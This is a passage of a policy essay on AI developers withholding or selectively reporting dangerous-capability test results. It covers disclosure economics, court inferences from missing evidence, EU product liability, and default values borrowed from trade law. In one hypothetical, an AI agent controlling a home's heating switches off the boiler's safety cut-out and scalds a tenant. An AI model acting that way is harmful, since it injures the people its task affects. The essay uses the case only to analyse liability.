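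From 2028, the Illinois auditor should catch this omission. The auditor can see from the framework that a second result should exist, and has a right to the materials needed to check. Omitting a score of 30 would almost certainly be a material deviation, which the report must describe. Because the audit is annual, the public might still wait a long time to find out, and the developer could have replaced the model by then. The developer might also redact the score on public safety grounds, so readers would learn only that something was missing.

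The state's case is much harder if the framework promises only "appropriate biology testing". The developer could argue that the second set was exploratory and not an assessment under the framework. It could also argue that the tasks tested knowledge available in textbooks, because the laws exclude risks from information publicly accessible in a similar form. The state would have to rely on the ban on misleading statements and show that nobody could reasonably call the risk low after seeing the 30. An Illinois auditor might find the second set in the computing records, but only if the auditor chose to look there.

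SB 813 and AB 1405 would help only if the developer hired an auditor, gave it the relevant records and let the public see the report. An evaluator hired under the White House accord might run its own biology tasks and get a similarly alarming score, but that wouldn't reveal that the developer had omitted its score.

An employee may be the most likely source in all these cases. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the authorities. A member of the biology team would probably qualify. Illinois also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The amended RAISE Act has no separate section on whistleblowers, so an employee in New York would have to rely on general employment law.

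The result could also come out in court. The Illinois act gives injured people no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights intact, and a plaintiff's lawyers could demand the developer's internal test records. They could do so only after someone has been harmed, and none of the three disclosure laws requires the developer to keep records of an unpublished test until then.

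## Does counting silence against a developer make it disclose?

In California or New York, the omitted biology test might stay hidden for years, because no official would know to ask for it. Customers, insurers and courts could still treat every missing result as a bad one. Developers with good results would then have a reason to publish them, and readers could infer that the unpublished results were bad. Economists worked out this argument in 1981, and courts already apply versions of it.

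### Five developers

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with a box of apples. A seller knows how many apples are in a closed box, while buyers know only that it holds between 0 and 100. The seller can't lie, but he can be vague or say nothing. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, credit the argument to both Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who published his version the same year.

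Suppose five developers have run the same test, and their models' true danger scores are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. Each developer wants readers to believe its score is low. Readers know the five scores but not which developer has which, so they assign each silent developer the average score of all the developers still silent.

| Scores still unpublished | How readers score silence | Who gains by publishing |
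|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | The developers with 10 and 20 |
| 30, 40, 50 | 40 | The developer with 30 |
| 40, 50 | 45 | The developer with 40 |
| 50 | 50 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. The developer with a score of 50 gains nothing by publishing it, but staying silent no longer hides it, because readers can work it out. The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If a developer reports only that its score is "below 45 percent", readers should assume 40.

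The argument's assumptions fit Grossman's example of a seller of apples better than they fit AI models. The seller can't lie, anyone can check his statement afterwards at no cost, and buyers know he has counted the apples. A danger score, however, is expensive to check. A claim such as "the risk is low" resembles another of Grossman's examples, a seller's promise that a product will make the buyer happy, which no third party can easily verify.

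Each developer in the example also has only one result. A developer that ran a test ten times can publish only its lowest score without appearing silent. A sceptical reader would apply Grossman's reasoning to the number of runs and treat "7 of 50" as the lowest of many scores unless the developer states how many times it ran the test. That would give a developer that ran the test once a reason to say so, provided readers could check.

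### When readers don't know who has tested

A developer may be silent because it has no result, so a developer with a bad result can stay silent and look like one that has none. Dye added the possibility of having no result to the theory in 1985, and Hummel and colleagues show that it prevents full disclosure in a wide range of cases.

Suppose each of the five developers has a result only half the time, whatever its true score, and readers can't tell which ones do. The developers without results have an average score of 30. If those that know they have 40 or 50 also stay silent, they make up another 20 percent of all cases (half of two-fifths), with an average of 45. Readers should therefore score silence at

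(0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 45) / 0.7, or about 34.

A developer with a result of 30 will publish it, since 30 is better than the 34 that readers assume for silent developers. Developers with 40 or 50 will stay silent, and no more developers will disclose. That assumption is the correct average for silent developers, but it is too low for the most dangerous model and too high for a typical untested one. About 29 percent of silent developers are hiding a bad result, and readers can't tell which ones.

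More testing makes silence more informative. If developers have results 90 percent of the time, readers should score silence at about 43, so a developer with a result of 40 will publish. In this example, that developer will publish once the share with results passes five-sixths, while the developer with 50 will stay silent until readers are certain that everyone has tested. A duty to test, with some way to confirm compliance, therefore matters as much as a duty to disclose. In theory, the duty to test could even bring about most disclosure by itself, because silence is easy to interpret when readers know that a developer has a result.

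Real developers publish some alarming results, as Anthropic did when Opus 5 scored above its threshold on two virology tasks. Hummel and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their model, a company that cares only about its share price withholds extremely bad news and discloses moderately bad news, while a company whose interests largely match its investors' does the opposite. By analogy, a developer that also fears a catastrophe might publish a score of 50, the more alarming result, and withhold a 40. A less flattering explanation for some tests is that publishing a high score for hacking or biology also advertises a capable model.

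### Do people read silence this way?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game much like the five-developer example. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, so they had no reason to excuse silence as ignorance.

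Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, although the theory predicts that every sender with a number above 1 will report it. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, so withholding a low number was often a sensible choice. The receivers' guesses matched their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misunderstood what silence meant and weren't just guessing carelessly.

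Even a fairly large minority of sceptical readers may not be enough to force disclosure. Suppose all five developers have results and everyone knows it, but three in five readers assume a silent developer's result is 30, the average for all five developers. The other two in five work out that the silent developers have 40 and 50, and assume 45. The average assumption is then 36, so the developers with 40 and 50 are both better off silent. That is nearly the same outcome as when half the developers have no results.

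Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. People who read system cards rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a silent developer knew. Insurers and regulators might do better if they could compare past silences with records that came out later. VoxEU, an economics website, advises policymakers to help customers "understand the sound of silence". For AI, a standard form with a space for each expected test could at least help readers notice the blanks. A laboratory game can't show how a regulator with expert staff would behave, but it is a reason not to rely on ordinary readers to be sceptical of silence.

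### What courts infer from missing evidence

A court can require the scepticism that the receivers lacked. In an adverse inference, it treats evidence that a party withholds or destroys as unfavourable to that party. The conditions are strict. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which deals with lost electronic records, a court may presume that the records were unfavourable, or tell jurors to presume it, only if:

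- the party should have kept the records because a lawsuit had begun or was foreseeable
- it lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them
- nobody can restore or replace them
- it intended to deprive the other side of their use in the lawsuit

If a party still has the evidence but disobeys an order to produce it, Rule 37(b) allows the court to treat the disputed facts as established.

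These conditions fit the disclosure model. Silence is a reliable sign of bad news when the silent party has evidence and no innocent reason to withhold it, and courts try to confirm both before they punish anyone. But the conditions leave large gaps. A developer that never ran a test escapes the inference because it has destroyed nothing. One that deletes all its transcripts after a month, before anyone has threatened to sue, would usually escape it too. Cen, Ismael and Zheng's *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* describes a Canadian visa case in which the applicant could not examine the spreadsheets that immigration officers had used, partly because they lasted only a day.

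Courts can sometimes order a developer to keep records before they are lost. Cen and colleagues report that by June 2025, the court in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI had ordered OpenAI to keep its models' outputs, including chats that users had deleted. But that order came after the lawsuit began, and an order at that stage would be too late to save test records that a developer had already deleted.

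### Europe's presumption of a defect

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets a clearer penalty for withholding evidence. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (A May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December, because neither the old directive nor the new one covered products launched on that day.) Member states must write its rules into national law.

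Suppose an AI agent controls a family's heating. It switches off the boiler's safety cut-out, and the boiler scalds a tenant. The developer had run several tests to see whether the agent disables safety devices, but published only the best result. Under Article 10, the tenant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Under Article 9, if he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, perhaps using the agent's activity log and his medical records, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", to the extent necessary and proportionate.

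If the developer then fails to disclose the other tests, the court must presume that the product was defective. The tenant would still have to prove his injury. The court would presume that the defect caused it if injuries of this kind are typical of such a defect. The developer can rebut either presumption, but not by relying on the secrecy of its own records.

The Directive's recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, describe the presumption of a defect as an incentive to disclose. They also say evidence includes documents the defendant must create by compiling or classifying material it already has. The tenant could therefore ask for a list of every run of the relevant tests, which is much more useful than the transcripts of one run. Courts should prevent unfocused searches, so a request for "all safety records" would probably fail.

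"At the defendant's disposal" is an important limit, because a developer that never tested the agent has no results to withhold. Three other provisions reduce the advantage of not testing:

- The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk that caused the damage. A claimant might argue that the AI Act's duty to evaluate the most advanced models is such a requirement, although it isn't clear that a court would agree.
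- Even after full disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them and shows that they are likely. The recitals mention machine learning as one source of such difficulty, and don't expect the claimant to explain how the AI system works.
- Under Article 11, a developer can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. That depends on what was discoverable, so a developer can't escape just because it chose not to look.

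The Directive does little for people who want to know about a model's dangers before it hurts anyone. Only people who have suffered damage, or those who claim on their behalf, can use it. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not property used only for professional purposes or data used for professional purposes. The recitals also leave disclosure by third parties to national law, so a claimant may have trouble getting results that only an outside evaluator kept.

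Other claims, such as those for discrimination by a hiring system, still depend largely on national rules about fault. The European Commission argued that such rules were unsuited to AI because a system's opacity can make it very difficult or prohibitively expensive for victims to prove who did something wrong. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2022) explains. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Even if it had passed, it would not have covered cases in which an AI system only gave information to a human who made the decision, according to the think tank cep.

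In *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, Hiller and Sewell (2025) propose that American judges adopt a broader rule. Courts would presume that an AI system had malfunctioned if it was advanced, opaque and used to make consequential decisions about individuals. Its developer or vendor could rebut the presumption by explaining the decision. Hiller and Sewell apply the idea to an employment discrimination lawsuit.

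Unlike an adverse inference, this presumption doesn't require the claimant to show that the developer withheld anything. It addresses the problem of untested systems because a developer with no test results would need to produce some. But almost every large AI model is opaque, so the presumption would apply to candid developers as well as secretive ones, and the outcome would depend on what courts accept as an adequate explanation. The proposal also doesn't fit tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, since those don't involve an AI system making a decision about an individual.

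### Why claimants rarely get that far

A court can penalise a developer for withholding evidence only after deciding that the developer should hand it over. Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" at this stage, because claimants can't justify a request without details of the evidence and can't get those details unless the court grants the request. To request the results of a second set of biology tasks, for example, a person harmed by an AI model might first need to know that the developer ran them.

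Two cases about TrueAllele, a program that matches DNA samples, show how much a defendant's access to source code depends on luck. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a California court denied access, partly because published descriptions of the method and existing studies seemed sufficient. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court granted it, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven validation studies. The defence could also point to an earlier code review of a similar program, which had found an undocumented choice that made defendants look more likely to be guilty. Without that review, the defence would have had a much weaker case.

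Access doesn't guarantee usable evidence either. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI gave the news publishers two virtual machines to search its training data for their articles. The *Times* said it had spent more than 150 hours searching when one machine lost all the publishers' programs and search results. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed improper handling of the system. When the publishers asked OpenAI to admit facts about the data instead, it objected that they had made nearly 500 million requests. The court seems to have settled on a search for web addresses and six-word sequences, which could miss articles that other sites had paraphrased.

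Safety test records would usually be much smaller than a training set, so this kind of dispute might be easier to resolve. But a claimant would still need experts to interpret the transcripts and computing power to rerun the tests. Cen and colleagues list both among seven advantages developers have in court, along with control of the model, data, documentation, usage logs and infrastructure. Their evidence comes from selected cases, so it doesn't show how often these obstacles defeat a valid claim.

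Under one proposal, a court would first ask whether the claimant could prove the case with the evidence already available, and whether they could prove it with the developer's level of access. The court would consider ordering more access only if the claimant could prove the case with the developer's access but not without it. This is a sensible test of whether silence matters, although a judge may find it hard to apply without seeing the developer's records.

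### Do trade secrets justify silence?

Developers have honest reasons to withhold some evidence. A transcript may reveal how a model works, how to get past its safeguards, or how to make a pathogen. If readers count all silence as bad news, they will penalise a developer for protecting such information.

Secrets also weaken the inference in the disclosure model. Suppose all five developers have results, but publishing would hurt each of them as much as a 12-point increase in its danger score. The developers with 40 and 50 could then both stay silent. Readers would score their silence at 45, the average of the two, while publishing would leave the developer with 40 as badly off as a score of 52.

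How much disclosure harms a developer depends on who sees the evidence and how much of it they see. A score and the number of runs reveal little about how a model works, so a developer can hardly cite trade secrecy as a reason to omit them. Transcripts are more sensitive, but a court or regulator can read them without publishing them. The Product Liability Directive requires member states to let courts protect trade secrets during and after a case, and its recitals suggest limiting who may see documents or attend hearings, and providing redacted versions. A developer that refuses to disclose even on those terms has a much weaker excuse, and a court could then reasonably count the refusal against it. Other kinds of access can sometimes replace the most sensitive records.

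Grossman also considers sellers who can't prove their product's quality. They can offer a warranty against failure, and buyers should be suspicious of anything less than a full one. A developer might similarly promise to compensate anyone harmed by a danger that its secret tests supposedly ruled out. A company could compensate a scalded tenant this way, but no company could credibly promise to cover the losses from a pandemic.

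### Would developers stop testing?

If a bad result can delay a release or lose a lawsuit, a developer might prefer not to know. The five-developer example shows that a duty to disclose does have this problem. Suppose again that half the developers have results, so that readers score silence at 34. If a developer tests in secret, publishes a score of 30 or less and hides anything higher, it can expect readers to score it at about 26 on average, which is about eight points better than if it had not tested.

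If the law forces developers to publish every result but doesn't require them to test, silence means only that a developer hasn't tested, so readers score that developer at 30. A developer that tests can also expect 30 on average, so it gains nothing from the test and, if the test costs money, has a reason not to run it. The rule stops selective reporting, but it also removes the reward that led developers to test.

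This is an argument for requiring developers to test and penalizing those that have no result. A register of tests could help show who had complied. If higher scores are worse and the average test result is 30, scoring every untested model at 50 would give developers a strong reason to test. The score for an untested model should normally be at least as bad as the worst result a developer expects. Otherwise, a developer that expects 50 will still prefer not to test if untested models are scored at 40.

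Liability without fault also encourages developers to test. Under the Product Liability Directive, a developer pays for the damage caused by a discoverable defect whether or not it knew about it, so it saves money if a test lets it fix the defect before release. The incentive is weaker if victims rarely sue or can't prove what caused their injuries. A bad test result is more dangerous to the developer where liability depends on fault, because a claimant can use it to show that the developer knew of the risk.

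A duty to test can also backfire if the developer chooses the test, because it could avoid the penalty for silence by running fifty easy tasks. To prevent this, the rules have to specify which tests count, how hard the testers must try, and what happens when a developer can't run the required tests.

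## Can an ordered list of fallback methods prevent selective reporting?

A rule can settle in advance what happens when evidence is missing. Suppose a water company bills customers by reading their meters. If its staff can't get into a house, the company uses a reading the customer sends in. If the customer sends nothing, it uses last year's consumption, and if it has no figure for last year, it charges a high fixed amount. This rule has four parts: the preferred evidence, an ordered list of substitutes, a condition for moving to the next one, and a default value at the end.

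Under a similar rule for safety evaluations, developers would know the consequences of a missing transcript. The rule could remove the benefit of withholding evidence that a regulator knows to ask for, but would do much less about tests that nobody outside the company knows about. Trade law has three versions of this rule in use, which differ mainly in how they treat a firm that supplies nothing.

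### Customs: six methods and no penalty

Many import duties are a percentage of the value of the goods, so importers have a reason to understate it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets common trade rules for its member countries. The WTO's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VII* gives customs officers six ways to find the value:

1. the price the importer actually paid, with some adjustments
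2. the price of identical goods from the same country, exported to the same destination at about the same time
3. the price of similar goods, on the same terms
4. the resale price in the importing country, minus the usual profit, transport costs and duties
5. the cost of production, plus the usual profit and general expenses
6. any other reasonable method that fits the agreement's principles and uses data available in the importing country

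Officers may use a method only when they can't determine the value with the previous one, according to a guide from the Jamaica Customs Agency (2020). The importer can change the order only by asking officers to try the cost of production before the resale price.

Suppose a shop imports 500 bicycles from its sister company and declares a price of $100 each. Customs officers can't reject that price just because the companies are related. If they think the relationship influenced the price, they must tell the shop why and give it a chance to respond. The shop can keep its price by showing that it is close to a value customs has accepted for similar sales. If the shop can't show this, the officers look for sales of identical bicycles to an unrelated importer. If they find two such sales, at $140 and $150 per bicycle, they must use the lower price.

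If they find no sales of identical or similar bicycles, they turn to the resale price. The shop sells each bicycle for $220, and the usual deductions of $75 leave $145. But the sister company's accounts show production costs, expenses and profit totaling $130, so the shop asks for the method based on production costs to be used first. With a 10 percent duty, this saves the shop $750 on the shipment.

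The agreement aims for a neutral value, not a worst-case one. Even under the last method, officers can't use minimum values, fictitious values or the higher of two alternatives. This protects an honest importer that has lost an invoice, but a shop that paid $160 would owe less duty if officers had to fall back on $140. According to WCO News, the magazine of the World Customs Organization, the agreement is also meant to address under-invoicing, but nothing in the order of methods penalizes losing an invoice.

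### Anti-dumping: a penalty for refusing to cooperate

A company dumps goods when it exports them for less than their normal value, which is usually their price at home. The importing country can then charge an extra duty based on the difference, called the dumping margin. The evidence is in the exporter's accounts, often on another continent, so investigators depend on the exporter's answers to their questionnaires.

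Article 6.8 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement lets investigators use the "facts available" when necessary information is missing or a company significantly impedes the investigation. Annex II limits this power. Investigators should specify in detail what they want and warn the company what will happen if it doesn't answer. They should use any answer that is verifiable, on time and usable without undue difficulty. If a company did its best, they shouldn't reject its data just for being imperfect. They should explain why they reject evidence, and take special care when they rely on other sources, such as the complaint by the company's competitors. But under the annex, a company that withholds information may get a worse result.

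American trade law has separate rules for filling a gap in the evidence and for punishing the company that caused it. Under the U.S. Code's *Determinations on basis of facts available*, the Commerce Department fills gaps from other sources whenever necessary information is missing, late or unverifiable. It may choose facts that are unfavourable to a company only if the company failed to act "to the best of its ability" in answering a request. It can then use any dumping margin from proceedings under the same anti-dumping order, including the highest. Since 2015 the law has also specified that officials need not estimate what the margin would have been if the company had cooperated. The aim, in words quoted by the U.S. Court of International Trade, is to keep a company from getting "a more favorable result by failing to cooperate".

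The penalty can be severe. The Commerce Department gave an exporter called China Kingdom a rate of 223.01 percent, the highest for any company in that review, after finding that the exporter had not done its best to supply information. The U.S. Court of International Trade held that the decision lacked substantial evidence and exceeded the department's authority.

Korea won parts of a similar dispute at the WTO. A panel found that the department had used facts available against Hyundai Steel without addressing reporting difficulties that the company had raised repeatedly. The department had also disregarded some of Hyundai's information, even though it had apparently verified many pieces of it. The panel sided with the department on another group of sales because nobody could verify Hyundai's data, even if the company had done its best. These disputes show that a regulator can create a gap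 in the evidence by asking for it badly, but they don't show how often officials misuse the penalty, because disputes that reach a court or panel are unlikely to be typical.

### The carbon levy: a default value with a mark-up

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers for the greenhouse gases emitted in producing goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser, starting with imports in January 2026. An importer can report a factory's actual emissions, which an accredited verifier must check, or use a default value for the product and country. The default is the country's average plus a mark-up of 10 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028, as OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* (2025) reports.

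The mark-up allows for factories that emit more than their national average, according to the regulation's recitals, which appear in Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2025), a Norwegian record of EU law. Where reliable data are lacking, the default should come from the ten exporting countries with the most polluting production. If a manufacturer can't identify where one of its materials came from, the importer must use the value for the most polluting country. Otherwise, a company that bought material from a highly polluting country could save money by claiming not to know its origin.

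Suppose a country's steel plants emit an average of 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel. The default value under the EU's carbon border levy is then 2.2 tonnes in 2026 and 2.6 from 2028. A plant that emits 1.8 tonnes has a reason to prove it, but a plant that emits 3 tonnes is better off with the default in every year. Its customers can use the default because importers may now choose freely between actual and default values, according to Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM*. In the levy's trial phase, importers could use defaults only as a fallback.

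The default is also an average for all of a country's plants, although the dirtiest plants have the most reason to use it. In the five-developer example, readers gave each silent developer the average score of those still silent, and that average rose as the safer developers published. The EU's average doesn't rise when cleaner plants start reporting their own figures, so the mark-up has to make up the difference.

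The British version, which starts in January 2027, is supposed to ensure that default values give no advantage over actual ones, according to SteelOrbis' *UK publishes illustrative CBAM rate and default emissions values* (2026). But for the first two years, each steel product has one default for all countries, with a 10 percent mark-up. The default for one type of hot-rolled coil is 3.468 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. If a plant actually emits 4 tonnes, its customers would pay about £5 less per tonne of steel by using the default, at the government's illustrative rate of £9.69 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The British rules allow defaults only where importers can't determine actual emissions, so their success will depend on how strictly officials apply that condition.

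Default values also attract lobbying. S&P Global's *EU CBAM committee approves revised default, benchmark carbon intensity values* (2025) reports that officials changed several of the EU's default values after industry objected, and that a European commissioner justified a mark-up of only 1 percent for fertilisers as a way to avoid price increases. Default values can also contain errors. Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2026) records that the Commission corrected a series of copying errors in its tables in July 2026. The Commission had left out values for products from seven countries and territories, including Albania and Zambia, so importers had to use general values that were at least as high.

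It is too early to know whether the mark-ups will persuade companies to measure their emissions. *EU's CBAM just became much tougher* (Maimele, 2026) argues that South African exporters can no longer rely on defaults and must invest in measurement, but warns that the country doesn't have enough verification capacity. Verifiers must visit a plant in the first year and then at least once every two years (National Law Review, *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, 2026). They could access the levy's official registry only from September 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance*, 2026). Some clean plants may therefore pay the mark-up because they can't find a verifier. Small AI developers could face the same problem, since qualified evaluators are also scarce.

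### An illustrative order for AI

The AI rules described so far contain parts of this device. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission move from reviewing documents to testing the model, but sets no default score. The Product Liability Directive has a default, the presumption of a defect, but no list of substitute methods. The table below uses an invented example to show what a combined rule might look like for a reported result of "7 of 50".

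| Method, in order of preference | What happens | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full records and reproduction | The auditor gets the records of every run, rescores the transcripts and repeats the test | Tests that the developer left out of the records |
| Rerun on the developer's systems | The auditor runs the fifty tasks again on the developer's computers | Earlier runs with worse results |
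| Inspection of logs | The auditor reads the logs of the original runs | Abilities that the original test failed to bring out |
| Independent substitute test | The auditor runs its own tasks on the released model | Whether the developer reported its own test accurately |
| Assumption of danger | The regulator treats the model as if it had completed all fifty tasks | What the model can really do |

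The rule would also need to state when an auditor could move to the next method. An auditor might move from full records to a rerun if the transcripts contained instructions for making a pathogen and couldn't safely leave the building. It might move to the logs if the tested version no longer existed, and to its own tasks if a fault had destroyed the logs. The assumption of danger would apply if the developer also refused access for a substitute test.

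A weakness of this order is that its methods answer different questions, whereas all six customs methods estimate the value of the goods. A rerun with better tools is good evidence of what the model can do, but it can't replace the logs as evidence of whether the developer left out a worse run. A regulator would therefore need a separate order for each claim. To check completeness, it would start with the logs and go straight to the default if the developer couldn't produce them or equivalent records.

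### When can one kind of access replace another?

Cen and colleagues argue that courts too often treat access to an AI system as all or nothing, when different kinds of access can serve the same purpose. Richer documents and enough computing power to run systematic tests may partly make up for limited access to the model. Design documents, internal test results and supervised testing may be enough if a developer won't release its source code. The developer might prefer to offer a substitute that costs the claimant more to use if the original request would expose its most valuable secrets.

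They propose a three-part test for deciding such disputes in court. The court begins by asking whether the claimant needs more access and could prove the case with it, as the previous section described. It then compares the benefit of the requested access with its risk to the developer. The benefit is roughly what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. The risk is the developer's possible loss, weighted by how likely it is. The request succeeds if

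benefit of request / risk of request ≥ benefit of baseline / risk of baseline,

where the baseline is the minimum access needed to reproduce the basic elements of the legal claim. Finally, the developer can offer an alternative, which must be functionally equivalent for what the claimant wants to prove and must not lower the ratio of benefit to risk.

For a safety evaluation, the baseline might be the access needed to reproduce the score of 7: the tasks, the settings and enough use of the model. If this has a benefit of 20 and a risk of 10, the ratio is 2. The auditor's request for the transcripts of every run, with a benefit of 60 and a risk of 20, has a ratio of 3, so it passes. If the developer offers to let the auditor read all the transcripts in a secure room, the benefit is still 60 but the risk falls to 10, and the auditor should accept. If the developer offers only the transcripts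 of the published run, with a benefit of 20 and a risk of 4, the ratio rises to 5, but the offer fails because the auditor can't tell from those transcripts whether there were other runs.

This is a useful way to separate real substitutes from convenient ones, though there is no obvious way to measure the numbers. The ratio can also give a bad answer. If reproducing the score carried a risk of only 2, the baseline ratio would be 10 and the request for all the transcripts would fail, even though nothing less would reveal the missing runs. An AI rule should therefore first require that the baseline can answer the question.

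Cen and colleagues also let the developer accept an adverse inference instead of granting access. A company could then keep a valuable secret and face the consequences in the case. Whether this is fair depends on how adverse the inference is, which in an ordered list means the size of the default.

### How high should the default be?

The five developers still have danger scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, but now a regulator assigns a fixed score to any developer that supplies no acceptable evidence. The table shows how many points each developer gains or loses by withholding its result.

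| True score | Default of 30 | Default of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Loses 20 | Loses 40 |
| 20 | Loses 10 | Loses 30 |
| 30 | No change | Loses 20 |
| 40 | Gains 10 | Loses 10 |
| 50 | Gains 20 | No change |

With a default score of 30, the developers of the two most dangerous models gain by staying silent. A default of 50 removes that gain but hurts an honest developer that has lost its records. If that developer's true score is 20, it gets a score 30 points too high.

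How much this matters depends on how many honest developers lack evidence. Suppose there are 100 developers, 20 at each score, and one in ten has innocently lost its evidence. With a default of 30, all 40 developers who should score 40 or 50 get 30 instead, which is on average 15 points too low. With a default of 50, no score is too low, and the ten developers without evidence score on average 20 points too high. If understating a danger is much worse than overstating it, the higher default is better.

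In this example, 50 is the highest possible score. A real regulator wouldn't know the highest score, so the last step in the illustrative order is to assume that the model can complete all 50 tasks.

The methods in the middle of the list can reduce this penalty, provided they don't give developers a new way to gain. An independent evaluator with little time and weak tools will probably underestimate what the model can do. Suppose its score is anywhere from half to nine-tenths of the model's true score, and the developer can predict where in that range it will fall. A developer with a true score of 40 might then lose its own records if it expects an independent score of 20. The regulator could prevent this by doubling every independent score, much as the EU marks up its carbon values. An honest developer with a true score of 20 would then get at worst 36, which is double nine-tenths of 20.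 That score is still too high, but it is closer to the true score than 50 is.

The consequence of a default value matters as much as the value itself. A carbon mark-up adds to a bill, while assuming that a model is dangerous could keep it off the market. When a customs case takes time, the law lets importers collect their goods if they leave a guarantee that covers the duty. A regulator could similarly allow a limited release, with the safeguards it would require for a dangerous model, until the developer produced better evidence.

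### Who must prove that better evidence is unavailable?

The developer usually knows why a transcript is missing and the auditor doesn't, so the developer should have to show that it can't supply the preferred evidence. If the burden falls on the side seeking access, that side has to prove it needs evidence it hasn't seen, and court cases suggest how hard this can be. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which people contested access to the source code of TrueAllele, the DNA-matching program, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them, though these cases all concern one program.

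Developers will often cite secrecy as their reason for using a weaker method. But if an auditor can safely read a transcript in the developer's office, the transcript is available, and the developer shouldn't be allowed to skip it. When evidence is gone, American law offers a useful distinction between filling the gap and drawing an adverse inference. A developer that lost its logs in a fire could move to the next method without a penalty, but one that deleted them despite a duty to keep them would go straight to the default.

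The regulator should have obligations too. In Hyundai's case, officials made vague demands and then punished the company for an incomplete answer. To avoid repeating this, an AI regulator should have to specify the runs, versions and file formats it wants, allow enough time to provide them, consider what the developer does supply, and explain why any of it is inadequate. In a dispute about Egyptian duties on steel bars, a WTO panel accepted a deadline of two to five days for some answers, but only after considering whether the request was new and how the companies had behaved. A few days might be enough for a developer to copy existing logs but far too short to rebuild a test.

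### Steering towards a convenient method

The bicycle shop saved money because it could choose between two methods after seeing what each would produce. An AI developer would have the same opportunity if it could choose between a rerun and an inspection of logs. It would prefer the rerun if it had hidden several bad runs, and the logs if its original test was too weak to bring out the model's abilities. The auditor should choose the method instead, or use both and take the more worrying result. Customs law forbids officers from taking the higher of two values because the valuation is meant to be neutral, but a safety regulator may have good reason to lean towards caution.

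A developer can also influence the choice of method long before an audit. It could set its systems to delete transcripts after a week, or store the tested version where no visitor may use it. Only the weaker methods would then be available when the auditor arrived, and the developer could truthfully say so. A duty to keep records from the start of testing would prevent the simplest version of this tactic.

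The EU's rule for materials of unknown origin suggests another remedy. If a developer couldn't show which version of its model it had tested, the regulator could use the highest score of any version, so the developer would never gain by claiming not to know.

Mixing methods creates further opportunities for selective reporting. Under the carbon levy, importers can combine actual figures for some stages of production with defaults for some materials. Eurometal's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote* explains that once they use a default for a material, they can't use actual figures for the inputs that went into it. An AI developer might likewise supply excellent records for its chemistry tests and accept the default for biology. If the regulator averaged the two, the good chemistry result would offset part of the penalty for using the biology default, so the regulator should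 decide on safeguards for each danger separately.

### Tests that nobody asks about

An ordered list of fallback methods applies only when somebody notices that evidence is missing. American anti-dumping law, for example, penalises a company for withholding information that officials have "requested". In the earlier case of the omitted biology test, the developer published a score of 7 and left out a score of 30. If the auditor asks only for the records of the published test, the developer can supply them all, and the auditor never applies the default.

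A standing request for every dangerous-capability test would at least make omitting one a violation. If the auditor then found an undisclosed run in the records of computer use, the regulator would apply the default.

That threat deters a developer only if the chance of discovery is high enough. Here the developer publishes a score of 14 percent and hides one of 60. If the regulator's only response to finding the hidden test is to use the true score of 60, the developer loses nothing by trying. With a default of 100, it expects a score of

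14 × (1 − q) + 100 × q,

where q is the chance that the auditor finds the test. This exceeds 60 only when q is above 46/86, or about 53 percent. Catching more than half of such short tests would be difficult. The regulator could make do with a lower detection rate if it added a fine, or if it applied the default to every result in the system card.

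## What have outside reviewers found in developers' own risk reports?

Even if a regulator can't find every hidden test, it can have an outsider review the developer's whole argument. The developer writes the case that its model is safe enough and supplies the evidence, some of it confidential, and the reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. If the developer argues "7 of 50, so the risk is low", the reviewer might read the transcripts, question the choice of tasks and ask why seven counts as low, but would not normally rerun the tasks.

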